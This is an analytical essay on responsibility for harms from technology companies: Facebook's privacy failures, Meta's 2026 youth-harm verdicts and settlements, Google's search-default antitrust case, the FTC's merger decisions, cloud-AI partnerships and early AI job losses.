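If the quiz had collected data only from the people who took it, it would have reached 270,000 profiles instead of 87 million. Cambridge Analytica could have looked for data elsewhere, but no other company held the same data on Americans' friendships and interests. Facebook could have protected that data even if every rival social network was just as careless with its own, so competitive pressure explains little about this exposure.

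The evidence about Facebook's promises shows more clearly who was responsible than what effect the promises had. The speakers are known, the jury found the violations wilful, and Mathew found that employees had warned the company. Facebook could have described its practices accurately or said nothing. It is much harder to estimate how many users would have acted differently. Findings about the company also do not establish which individuals were responsible, and the reports of Mathew's order do not show which executive received each employee's warning. Zuckerberg's email comes closest to showing his own state of mind. On its face, it shows that he did not want to encourage people to change their settings, even though he told the public that they had control. But it does not prove that he knew every later statement was false.

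### The companies Facebook did not control

The structural account better explains the wider trend. Data brokers, which buy, combine and sell personal records, were compiling profiles of American consumers before Facebook existed. In a 2014 report on the industry, the FTC found that one broker had 3,000 categories of data on nearly every US consumer. Brokers would still have had these profiles if Facebook had been more honest.

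Face recognition is an even better example of how little one company's restraint may achieve. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said in 2011 that Google had built a tool for identifying people from their faces and had decided to withhold it. Several years later a small start-up, Clearview AI, copied billions of photographs from websites, including Facebook, and sold police forces a tool for searching them. Facebook demanded that it stop. Google's decision probably delayed the technology's arrival on the market by some years, but could not prevent it.

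Clearview still bears some blame. Its founders chose to collect the photographs without asking the people in them, and they could have declined to, as Google did. Someone else would probably have built a similar tool, which reduces the difference the founders made, but they could not have been sure of that.

Google's restraint could not prevent Clearview from selling its database, but one state's law limited those sales. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get consent before collecting scans of people's faces. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under that law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States.

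### Congress and the missing privacy law

The United States still has no general federal privacy law, though the FTC first asked Congress for online privacy legislation in 2000. Congress has instead regulated particular kinds of data, such as health records and information about young children. That leaves states to use whatever laws they have. States Newsroom reported Torrez's complaint that New Mexico's consumer-protection act dates from an economy that "didn't conceive of" companies of this size.

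Congress twice came close to passing a privacy law. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill that would have limited companies to the data they needed and given people the right to see, correct and delete their data. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it would override stronger protections in California, and the full House never voted on it. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, also opposed it because she thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, proposed a new bill together. The House committee cancelled its vote after Republican leaders objected.

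Identifiable people made these decisions and could have chosen otherwise, and after Cambridge Analytica they must have known the general risk. Europe had a comprehensive privacy law in force from 2018 and California from 2020, so legislation was evidently practicable. It is harder to say whether the bills offered a better alternative. Pelosi and Cantwell could reasonably fear that a weak federal law would override good state laws and then last for decades, and a legislator who blocks a flawed bill for that reason is not indifferent to privacy. It is fairer to criticize Congress as a whole, which had more than twenty years to agree on a better bill.

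A federal law like the 2022 bill would have applied to Facebook, data brokers and Clearview, so a company that complied would have had less reason to fear losing business to one that did not. How much privacy the law protected would have depended on enforcement. Facebook was already under a federal order when the quiz collected users' data, and the FTC did not penalise it until newspapers had widely publicised the story.

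## Did social media executives knowingly accept harm to young users?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and it can show people more ads the longer they stay. Critics therefore often cite social media as a case where incentives, rather than malice, make a technology harmful. In 2026 two juries and a judge ruled against Meta over harm to young users, and the lawsuits revealed some of what its executives had known.

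### How platforms rank posts

A platform gathers posts that a user might see. Machine-learning models trained on people's past behavior estimate how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or finish watching each post. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results to get a score for each post, and shows the highest-scoring posts first.

Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a complete viewing is worth 3. A 14-year-old has a 40 per cent chance of liking a friend's video and a 20 per cent chance of finishing it, so it scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. She has a 10 per cent chance of liking a video about extreme dieting but a 60 per cent chance of finishing it, so it scores 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9 and appears first. If she watches it, the models raise their estimates for similar videos, which can then rank higher even if nobody at the company wants her to see them.

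But people choose the weights. If a like were worth 3 points and a complete viewing 1, the friend's video would score higher, 1.4 to 0.9. In 2018, Facebook gave a substantial comment 30 times the weight of a like, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2019 that this practice stemmed from companies competing for a limited supply of attention, which he called a "race to the bottom of the brain stem". *Judge Dismisses Some Claims Against Zuckerberg in Meta AI Addiction Lawsuits* (2024), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, likewise treats recommendation and engagement optimisation as central to the harms alleged in court.

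On this view, an executive who worries about teenagers can do little to help them. If Instagram stopped playing videos automatically, bored users could open TikTok within seconds. Instagram would lose advertising revenue, and teenagers would spend as long on their phones as before.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The first case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old Californian known in court as Kaley, who said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, negligent in designing their platforms. Ten of the twelve jurors supported the verdict. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent and YouTube 30 per cent.

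Kaley's lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). They showed jurors a Meta document that said the company had to attract children "as tweens" if it wanted to "win big with teens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. These documents are good evidence that Meta knew children were using Instagram and wanted to attract them young. They don't show that executives believed the app was hurting children, though Kaley's lawyer said other documents did.

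Zuckerberg testified that safety had always been a priority. If people were having a bad experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, and $47 to give up Instagram, if their peers stayed. Yet they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Many people evidently use these apps because their friends do, so heavy use is poor evidence that the apps make them better off.

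The companies argued that many things can cause a child's distress. They pointed to records of abuse at home, and to Kaley's therapist, who had never noted social media as a factor. The jury only had to find that her compulsive use was a "substantial factor", not that the apps were the only cause.

The punitive damages bear most directly on whether anyone acted knowingly. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorised or approved the conduct. The jurors therefore thought somebody senior at each company had done more than make a careless mistake, but the award doesn't identify who. They did not find Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg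 In Landmark Trial*, though that is weak evidence of what he knew at the time.

In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies appealed in July. Kaley's case was a test for about 2,000 others, but the verdict is a finding about one woman. The next test trial was due in July, but the plaintiff, a Florida teenager, dropped his case against Meta days earlier that month. According to Constantin's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026), the other defendants had already settled with him.

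### New Mexico's case and the states' settlement

New Mexico sued Meta over child safety, separately from the privacy lawsuit in which Judge Mathew ordered the company to pay the state $25 billion. The state said Meta had failed to protect young users from sexual predators. On 24 March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for young users. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay another $567 million, into a fund for teenagers' mental health, and to change how young people use its apps.

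Biedscheid wrote that Meta "is not alone in this regard", but that its platforms are "a significant contributing factor" in the mental health crisis among New Mexico's young people (quoted by Ray (2026), in *Meta Hit With $567 Million Judgment in New Mexico Child Safety Case*). He accepted the part of the structural account that says several companies contributed, but he did not treat it as a reason to excuse Meta.

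In a bigger case, twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, and four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial in August 2026. They alleged that Meta knowingly designed features that encouraged compulsive use by young people. Meta settled with 51 attorneys general on 26 August, before the jury could decide the case. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had testified the day before, and Zuckerberg was still due to testify.

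The settlement covers the attorneys general's own claims. It does not release claims by individuals, schools or other government bodies, and private parties cannot sue to enforce it, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). An independent auditor will check compliance, and most of the obligations last ten years. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, did not join the settlement and said it did less for children than what his state had already won (Gioino, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026).

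Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years. The sum rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments (Insurance Journal, *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims*, 2026). Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures. It may think binding its rivals is worth another $4.9 billion, or it may not expect to pay. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the extra payments would ever come due, since the other companies were not part of the lawsuit, but she approved the deal (Daily Journal).

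### What Meta's staff proposed

The clearest evidence that a named executive refused a safeguard concerns filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Instagram banned them temporarily in 2019. Massachusetts alleged in a complaint partly made public in 2023 that Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice-president of product design, was among the executives who wanted to keep the ban. Zuckerberg refused in April 2020, writing that there was demand for the filters and that he had seen no data showing they were harmful. Stewart replied that she did not think it was the right decision given the risks. Meta responded that other platforms offered such filters and that it still banned those that directly promoted cosmetic surgery.

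If the complaint is accurate, Zuckerberg knew that senior colleagues feared harm but did not accept that they had shown it. He could have kept the ban on the filters while Meta gathered evidence. It is unclear how much good this would have done, since nobody has measured how many girls the filters harmed.

A second proposal was to make teenagers' accounts private by default, so that adult strangers could not easily contact them. Meta's researchers recommended the change in 2019, according to a brief filed by school districts and other plaintiffs in the federal litigation and made public in November 2025. Meta's growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams then all supported the change, but Meta did not make it then. Instagram adopted the default for new users under 16 in 2021 and for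 all teenagers from 2024. Meta said the brief relied on cherry-picked quotations.

The growth team's estimate would be strong evidence that Meta had weighed safety against growth. The estimated loss also looks bearable for a company that took in about $86 billion in 2020 and had more than a billion Instagram users. But the brief's public account doesn't establish which executive made the final decision.

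Meta introduced "Take a Break" to remind teenagers to close Instagram. The states accused Mosseri of promoting the feature publicly although very few teenagers used it, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). Mosseri denied hiding safety information from the public (Good Morning America). If the accusation is right, Meta could have switched the reminders on for every teenager, or at least published how few used them.

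### Whether Zuckerberg can be sued personally

Families in 25 lawsuits tried to hold Zuckerberg personally liable for concealing the risks to children. They alleged he had kept tight control over design decisions and ignored repeated warnings from staff. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed these claims in April 2024, let the families revise them, and rejected them again that November. "Control of corporate activity alone is insufficient", she wrote, as Insurance Journal (2024) reported. An officer is usually liable only for wrongdoing he took part in or directed, and she found that the families had given too little detail about what Zuckerberg himself had done.

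She ruled only on the allegations and accepted that discovery might reveal "a more active participation and direction by Zuckerberg" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Avoids Personal Liability in Meta Addiction Suits*). In New Mexico, Biedscheid also dropped Zuckerberg from the child-safety case in May 2024, but without prejudice, so the state may try again. He said the evidence might change his view (Fortune (2024)). These rulings leave open whether Zuckerberg deserves moral blame. If the account of the filters is accurate, he made that decision himself, so blaming him for it would not depend on his job title.

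Meta may have to pay more of its own costs than its directors did in the Delaware privacy case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2026), a Delaware judge held in February 2026 that Meta's liability insurers do not have to pay for its defence, because the addiction lawsuits alleged only intentional conduct. The judge was interpreting the complaints and did not find that the conduct was intentional.

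### Does social media damage teenagers' mental health?

Meta and Google told the Los Angeles jury that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. Researchers disagree about this. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Serious harm to a minority can be missed in an average, but these findings are good reasons to doubt that the apps explain most teenage unhappiness.

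Studies that can separate cause from correlation tend to find harm, though it is usually small. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened after it arrived, and the effect was about a fifth as large as that of losing a job. But Facebook introduced its News Feed only in September 2006, so engagement ranking probably caused little of this harm. The study's evidence suggests that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which a ranking formula less focused on engagement would not necessarily stop.

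Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election. Those who left Instagram improved by 0.041 standard deviations more on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. Women under 25 seemed to account for most of the effect, although that analysis was exploratory and the study did not cover children.

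Such an effect is tiny for the average person but could still matter across a population. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 10 per cent of people fall below some threshold for poor mental health. If everyone improved by 0.041 standard deviations, about 9.3 per cent would fall below it, or roughly 7,000 fewer people per million.

Meta had run a smaller study of its own in 2020. According to the plaintiffs' brief, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the project. Meta said the method was flawed because people who expected to feel better without Facebook might report that they did. The objection is fair, and it applies to other studies in which people know they have left a platform. But a company that wanted to know whether leaving Facebook helped people could have designed a better study.

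The internal research that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021 also had mixed findings. Its most famous line, from one slide, was that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, but this figure covered only girls who already had such issues. On most other problems in the survey, more struggling teenagers said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Still, Meta had a specific warning about body image from this slide by 2019, before Zuckerberg decided on the filters.

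Mike Masnick disputes that a platform's design can be harmful apart from what users post. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he imagines an Instagram with the same autoplay and recommendations but only videos of drying paint. He argues that nobody would be addicted to it, and concludes that the harm comes from the content. In US law, Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what users post. Masnick, who is no admirer of Meta, fears that lawyers will now relabel any complaint about content as a complaint about design, and that small websites will suffer most.

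His example shows that design cannot do harm without content, but design can still make a difference. In the ranking example above, changing the weights determined which of the same two videos the girl saw first. Masnick's legal worry is stronger, because every website has to put posts in some order, and a small forum cannot afford a five-week trial to defend its choice.

### Would teenagers have gone elsewhere?

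Experiments suggest that when adults spend less time on a social media platform, they move only part of that time to rival apps. When Guess and colleagues (2023) showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first, the users spent much less time on those platforms, and there were signs that the Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube. But when Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, those people spent less time online overall and more time with family and friends. Teenagers may switch apps more readily than these adults did.

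A safeguard protects the teenagers who stay on an app, even if many others leave. Suppose 100 teenagers use an app that gives each a 10 per cent chance of some harm, and a safeguard would cut this to 6 per cent. If ten of them leave for a rival with a 15 per cent risk, the expected number harmed falls from 10 to 6.9. About 45 would have to leave before the safeguard did more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but Meta's reported estimate of 1.5 million lost users suggests that most teenagers would have stayed on Instagram if it had made their accounts private.

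Competition is therefore little excuse for the delay over private accounts. It is a stronger excuse for ranking by engagement, since a platform that stopped doing so would lose users' time and advertising to rivals, with uncertain benefit to teenagers. Executives could still have weighted the ranking differently for children, but it is hard to say how much harm that would have prevented.

A legislature could have limited every platform at once. In July 2024 the US Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care that their design features did not harm minors. House leaders did not bring the bill to a vote before that Congress ended. Some opponents feared that platforms would respond by removing lawful speech, a risk that Masnick also sees in the verdicts. Australia went further. From December 2025, it required the major platforms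 to keep out children under 16, so a company that obeyed the law would not lose those users to another company bound by it.

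## Who let a few companies dominate search and AI?

A search engine costs a lot to build but very little to offer to one more person. The company with the most users therefore has the lowest cost per user, an advantage that economists call increasing returns to scale. Zwetsloot and Dafoe feared that AI would strengthen this advantage and push markets towards monopoly, even if nobody broke a rule.

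### How the biggest company pulls ahead

Suppose that running a good search engine costs $1 billion a year plus $2 per user, and that advertising brings in $10 per user.

| Users | Cost per user | Yearly profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $102 | $920 million loss |
| 100 million | $12 | $200 million loss |
| 150 million | $8.67 | $200 million profit |
| 1 billion | $3 | $7 billion profit |

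All four companies offer the same product, but only the two largest can survive. User feedback then widens the gap between larger and smaller companies. Google's ranking software learns from what people click, so a company that handles more searches can produce better results, which attract more searches.

Now suppose that a phone maker can send 50 million users to whichever search engine it installs as the default. Those users are worth $400 million a year to either company, and they would turn the second company's loss into a profit. The leader therefore has an extra reason to outbid its rival, since winning keeps the rival unprofitable. The two causes of the leader's dominance overlap, because scale gives it the money to buy the contract and the contract stops the rival from reaching the same scale.

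### What Google paid to be the default

In October 2020 the US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google over contracts that made it the default search engine. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers for default placement for more than a decade. About half of all US searches went through defaults covered by these contracts. Mehta later wrote in the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the agreements had kept rivals from gathering the searches and data they needed to compete, and had discouraged others from investing or entering the market.

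Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021. Apple received the most, about $20 billion in 2022, under a deal that gave it 36 per cent of Google's revenue from searches in Safari. Eddy Cue, who runs Apple's services business, testified that he had negotiated the 2016 renewal with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Cue wanted a larger share than Google was offering, and they compromised. So identifiable people at both companies made the decision, although Apple was not a defendant and the ruling holds no executive personally liable.

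The evidence suggests that Google's leaders had good reason to know that defaults kept users away from rivals. In a 2007 email shown at the trial, Pichai, then a more junior manager, doubted that being the only search provider in Apple's Safari browser was good for users or would look good. He suggested encouraging Apple to offer Yahoo as an easy alternative. In 2020 Google's staff estimated that it would lose 60 to 80 per cent of its iPhone searches if it were no longer Safari's default. Google's leaders could still have believed that paying for defaults was lawful, since companies also pay for good shelf space in supermarkets. The record is incomplete because Google let employees' chat messages be deleted automatically. Mehta criticised how far the company went to "avoid creating a paper trail", but did not punish it for this.

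Google could have paid for placement without demanding exclusivity. In 2025 it told Mehta that it had already removed from its existing contracts the provisions he had found exclusionary, which is fair evidence that it could do business without them. Giving them up may have been easier in 2025 than in 2016, when a rival could have offered to pay for exclusivity instead.

### How much of its lead Google bought

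Even some of Google's opponents accept that it first came to dominate search by being better. Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government, writes in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that Google captured the search market "by making a superior tool". Google handled about 80 per cent of US searches by 2009 and nearly 90 per cent by 2020. It had been paying Apple since 2005, so contracts may have contributed to its 2009 share, but it had won most of its lead before smartphones were common.

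By the time of the trial, Google also had an enormous advantage in data. An expert for the government compared the distinct phrases people had typed into Google and Microsoft's Bing on computers, and found that 93 per cent appeared only on Google and 4.8 per cent only on Bing. Microsoft therefore had far fewer chances to learn what people wanted from an unusual search. Some of this gap came from the defaults.

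Cue testified that no price Microsoft could have offered would have made Apple switch to Bing. If that is true, Apple would probably have chosen Google even without the payments. But Google's estimate of the searches it would lose suggests that it thought being the default mattered, and it's hard to see why it would pay $20 billion a year for something it was certain to get free.

Mehta's ruling does not settle how much the contracts mattered. To find Google liable, he had to conclude only that they appeared reasonably capable of contributing significantly to its monopoly, not that Google would have lost the monopoly without them. Google (2025) relied on this distinction in its remedies brief, arguing that the government had not proved the causal connection needed for the measures it wanted. Mehta partly agreed. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States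 v. Google Search Case*, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser partly because the government had shown too weak a causal connection between Chrome and the harm to competition.

The best attempt to measure the causes is *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues that randomly assigned American desktop users to different conditions. When the researchers made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. They paid other Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third of those who accepted wanted to keep using it afterwards. When they changed people's default to Bing, many never changed it back. They estimated that Bing would gain 15 percentage points if users knew how good it was and faced no obstacles to choosing it. They also estimated that giving Microsoft Google's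 search data would improve Bing's results only slightly, which suggests that the data advantage matters less than the figures from the antitrust trial imply.

Fifteen points is a large gain for Bing, but it would leave Google with a big majority. The figure also doesn't isolate the effect of the contracts, since people can hold mistaken beliefs about Bing for other reasons. And the experiment tested Bing after Google had held the most valuable defaults for years. If Apple had divided its searches between several companies from 2010, one of them might have built a better search engine, or Apple might have built its own. Google would probably still have led without exclusive contracts, but by a smaller margin, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the difference.

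### What the judges ordered and refused

In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or its Gemini AI app. Google may pay partners a share of revenue to keep Google products in place, but only for a year at a time. It must give qualified competitors some of its search index and user data, and sell them search results while they build their own systems. The order lasts six years.

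He did not ban payments for default placement. He wrote that a ban would almost certainly do substantial and in some cases "crippling" harm to the companies receiving the money, and would also hurt consumers. Mozilla, for example, gets most of its revenue from Google, so cutting off payments might have ended Firefox, one of the few independent browsers. He also refused to require screens where users choose a search engine, because nobody had shown that they increased competition.

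Generative AI also influenced the decision. No witness at the first trial testified that it threatened search engines in the near term, but the first witness at the remedies hearing put it at the centre of the case. Mehta thought it might still change the market, although he found that no rival had yet taken market share from Google.

Both sides have appealed. In July 2026, enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported. The states say that without this change Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole verdict reversed.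 "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argued in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A reversal could remove the finding that Google broke the law, but it would not change who agreed to the payments or how large they were.

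In a separate case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised tools for buying and selling online advertising. In September 2026 she too declined to break up the company. Vaheesan objects that two judges have now found that Google broke the law but left it with the means of doing so. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out that US agencies have lost all three of their attempts to break up big technology companies. Judges have some discretion over remedies, but precedent limits it, and legislators could change the law if they wanted tougher remedies.

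### The FTC closes its inquiry

The FTC could have sued Google years earlier. In August 2012 its lawyers recommended a lawsuit, saying that Google copied content from rivals such as Yelp, made it difficult for advertisers to run the same campaigns on other search engines, and used contracts that stopped websites from offering rivals' search results. They warned of real harm to consumers and innovation. They did not recommend suing over the best-known complaint, that Google ranked its own services above competitors'. The agency's economists opposed a lawsuit.

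On 3 January 2013 the five commissioners, led by Jon Leibowitz, unanimously closed the inquiry into rankings. They accepted Google's written promises to change the first two practices. The promises did not cover the contracts with websites.

The public learned about the lawyers' advice in 2015, when the FTC accidentally released part of the memo to the Wall Street Journal. Three commissioners replied that their decision on search had followed the staff's recommendations. That was true of the rankings, but it doesn't explain why they took no action over the contracts.

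These commissioners made an identifiable decision, had a specific warning from their own lawyers, and had the legal power to sue. But the agency's economists gave them conflicting advice. Politico, which published more of the FTC's file in 2021, reported that the economists expected people to keep searching mainly on computers. That forecast made Google's deals to be the default search engine on phones look much less important than they became. The commissioners relied on a bad forecast from people whose job was to make forecasts, which is a milder fault than ignoring an obvious danger.

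The effect a lawsuit would have had is also uncertain. The Justice Department's case took almost five years from complaint to remedies. At that pace, an FTC case filed in January 2013 would have produced an order around the end of 2017, about eight years before Mehta's. But a case about contracts with websites might not have affected the payments to Apple. Europe offers a rough comparison. The European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018 over its contracts with Android phone makers, and Google then began offering many European phone buyers a choice of search engines. Google still handles about nine in ten searches there. An earlier American case would have needed a stronger remedy than Europe's to make a large difference.

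### Why the FTC lost to Meta

The same five commissioners had let Facebook buy Instagram for $1 billion, four months before they closed the Google inquiry. The FTC also let Facebook buy WhatsApp in 2014, but sued in 2020 to undo both purchases.

In February 2012 Facebook's finance chief asked Mark Zuckerberg why he wanted to buy Instagram, listing neutralising a potential competitor among the possible reasons. Zuckerberg said that this was part of it. Less than an hour later he wrote that he had not meant to suggest buying companies to stop them from competing.

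Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025 without having to decide what Zuckerberg meant. The FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, but Boasberg found that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube. Americans were spending only 17 per cent of their Facebook time and 7 per cent of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos and other material similar to what TikTok and YouTube offered. The FTC has appealed, and the US Chamber of Commerce was among those urging the appeals court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

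TikTok's success is good evidence against the idea that increasing returns make the largest company unbeatable. It reached the United States only in 2018, when Facebook had more than two billion users worldwide. Its owner, ByteDance, was already rich and spent heavily on advertising, so a small start-up might not have done the same. Still, the case somewhat supports regulators who would rather wait than break up a company that may soon face a new rival.

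But waiting put the FTC at a disadvantage. A challenge in 2012 would have concerned the market as it was then, when Instagram had 13 employees and TikTok did not exist. By 2025 the FTC had to prove its case in a very different market. Boasberg's ruling does not settle whether the commissioners were right to approve the purchase.

### The cloud companies' stakes in AI

No single company dominates AI models as Google dominates search. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models, and Google told Mehta that the field was highly competitive. Serving another user also costs more with a chatbot than with a search engine, because each answer takes a noticeable amount of computing power, so the largest developer gains less from spreading its fixed costs. Size is a clearer advantage for the companies that own the data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60 per cent of the world's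 cloud-computing market in 2025, by Synergy Research Group's estimate, and AI developers need vast amounts of that computing power.

In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on three partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic, in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion. In return the cloud companies received shares in the developers' revenue or equity, some rights to be consulted or to exercise control, and in some cases exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and for the partner developers to switch suppliers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about developers that compete with them. The staff did not find that the partnerships had broken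 the law.

The executives who signed these deals made choices about the terms. Developers needed the computing power, but they may not have needed to promise exclusivity to get it. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider but kept a right to match competing offers, which it gave up that October. These changes, which no court ordered, suggest that looser terms were workable, at least once OpenAI was large enough to bargain for them.

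Enforcers have done little about the partnerships. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI enough for the partnership to count as a merger it could investigate. That July the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. By the end of 2025 neither US antitrust agency had sued over any of the three deals. The regulators could hardly claim to be unaware of the risks, since the FTC's own staff had described them. They could reasonably say that nobody had yet shown any harm, though that defence will look weaker if a few cloud companies come to control AI.

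The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave, on average, an 18 per cent chance that AI-driven centralisation of power would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimate fell to 11 per cent.

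The study attributes the persistence of this and four other risks largely to structural causes, including "economies of scale in compute". It also cites the advantages of access to models and feedback between commercial and political power, both of which depend partly on what companies put in their contracts and what governments let them do. The study summarises the experts' written reasons but doesn't count how many experts gave each one.

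The experts assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and comparatively little to companies that supply computing power. The experts may have thought of Google and Microsoft mainly as developers, but the low rating is hard to reconcile with the FTC's report, in which cloud companies used their control of computing power to get money, information and influence from the developers who depended on them.

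## Who decides that AI will replace workers?

By late 2026 AI had put few Americans out of work, but it had probably made some first jobs harder to get. When a company announces layoffs, it is usually clear who decided on them, but it is much harder to find out who decided not to hire somebody.

### How many jobs AI has taken

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records covering millions of American workers through June 2026. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread displacement in these records. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

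The three economists call these findings descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both findings could be right, since a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop.

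Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The count excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink because departing workers aren't replaced. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. It also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres had grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

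Larger losses may still come. Goldman thinks AI could displace one worker in eleven, and finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). The small number of layoffs so far is therefore weak evidence of what employers will do in the next recession.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

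Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 54,694 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, less than 5 per cent of the total (BenefitsPRO, 2025), and for 142,393 in the same months of 2026, or 21 per cent (CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

Yet announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41 per cent, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Much of the fall was in government job cuts, but cuts elsewhere also fell by more than a fifth. Some employers may have started citing AI as the reason for cuts they would once have explained differently.

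The monthly figures also vary too much to measure what AI can do. Employers cited AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can change the total, and some describe long-range plans. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

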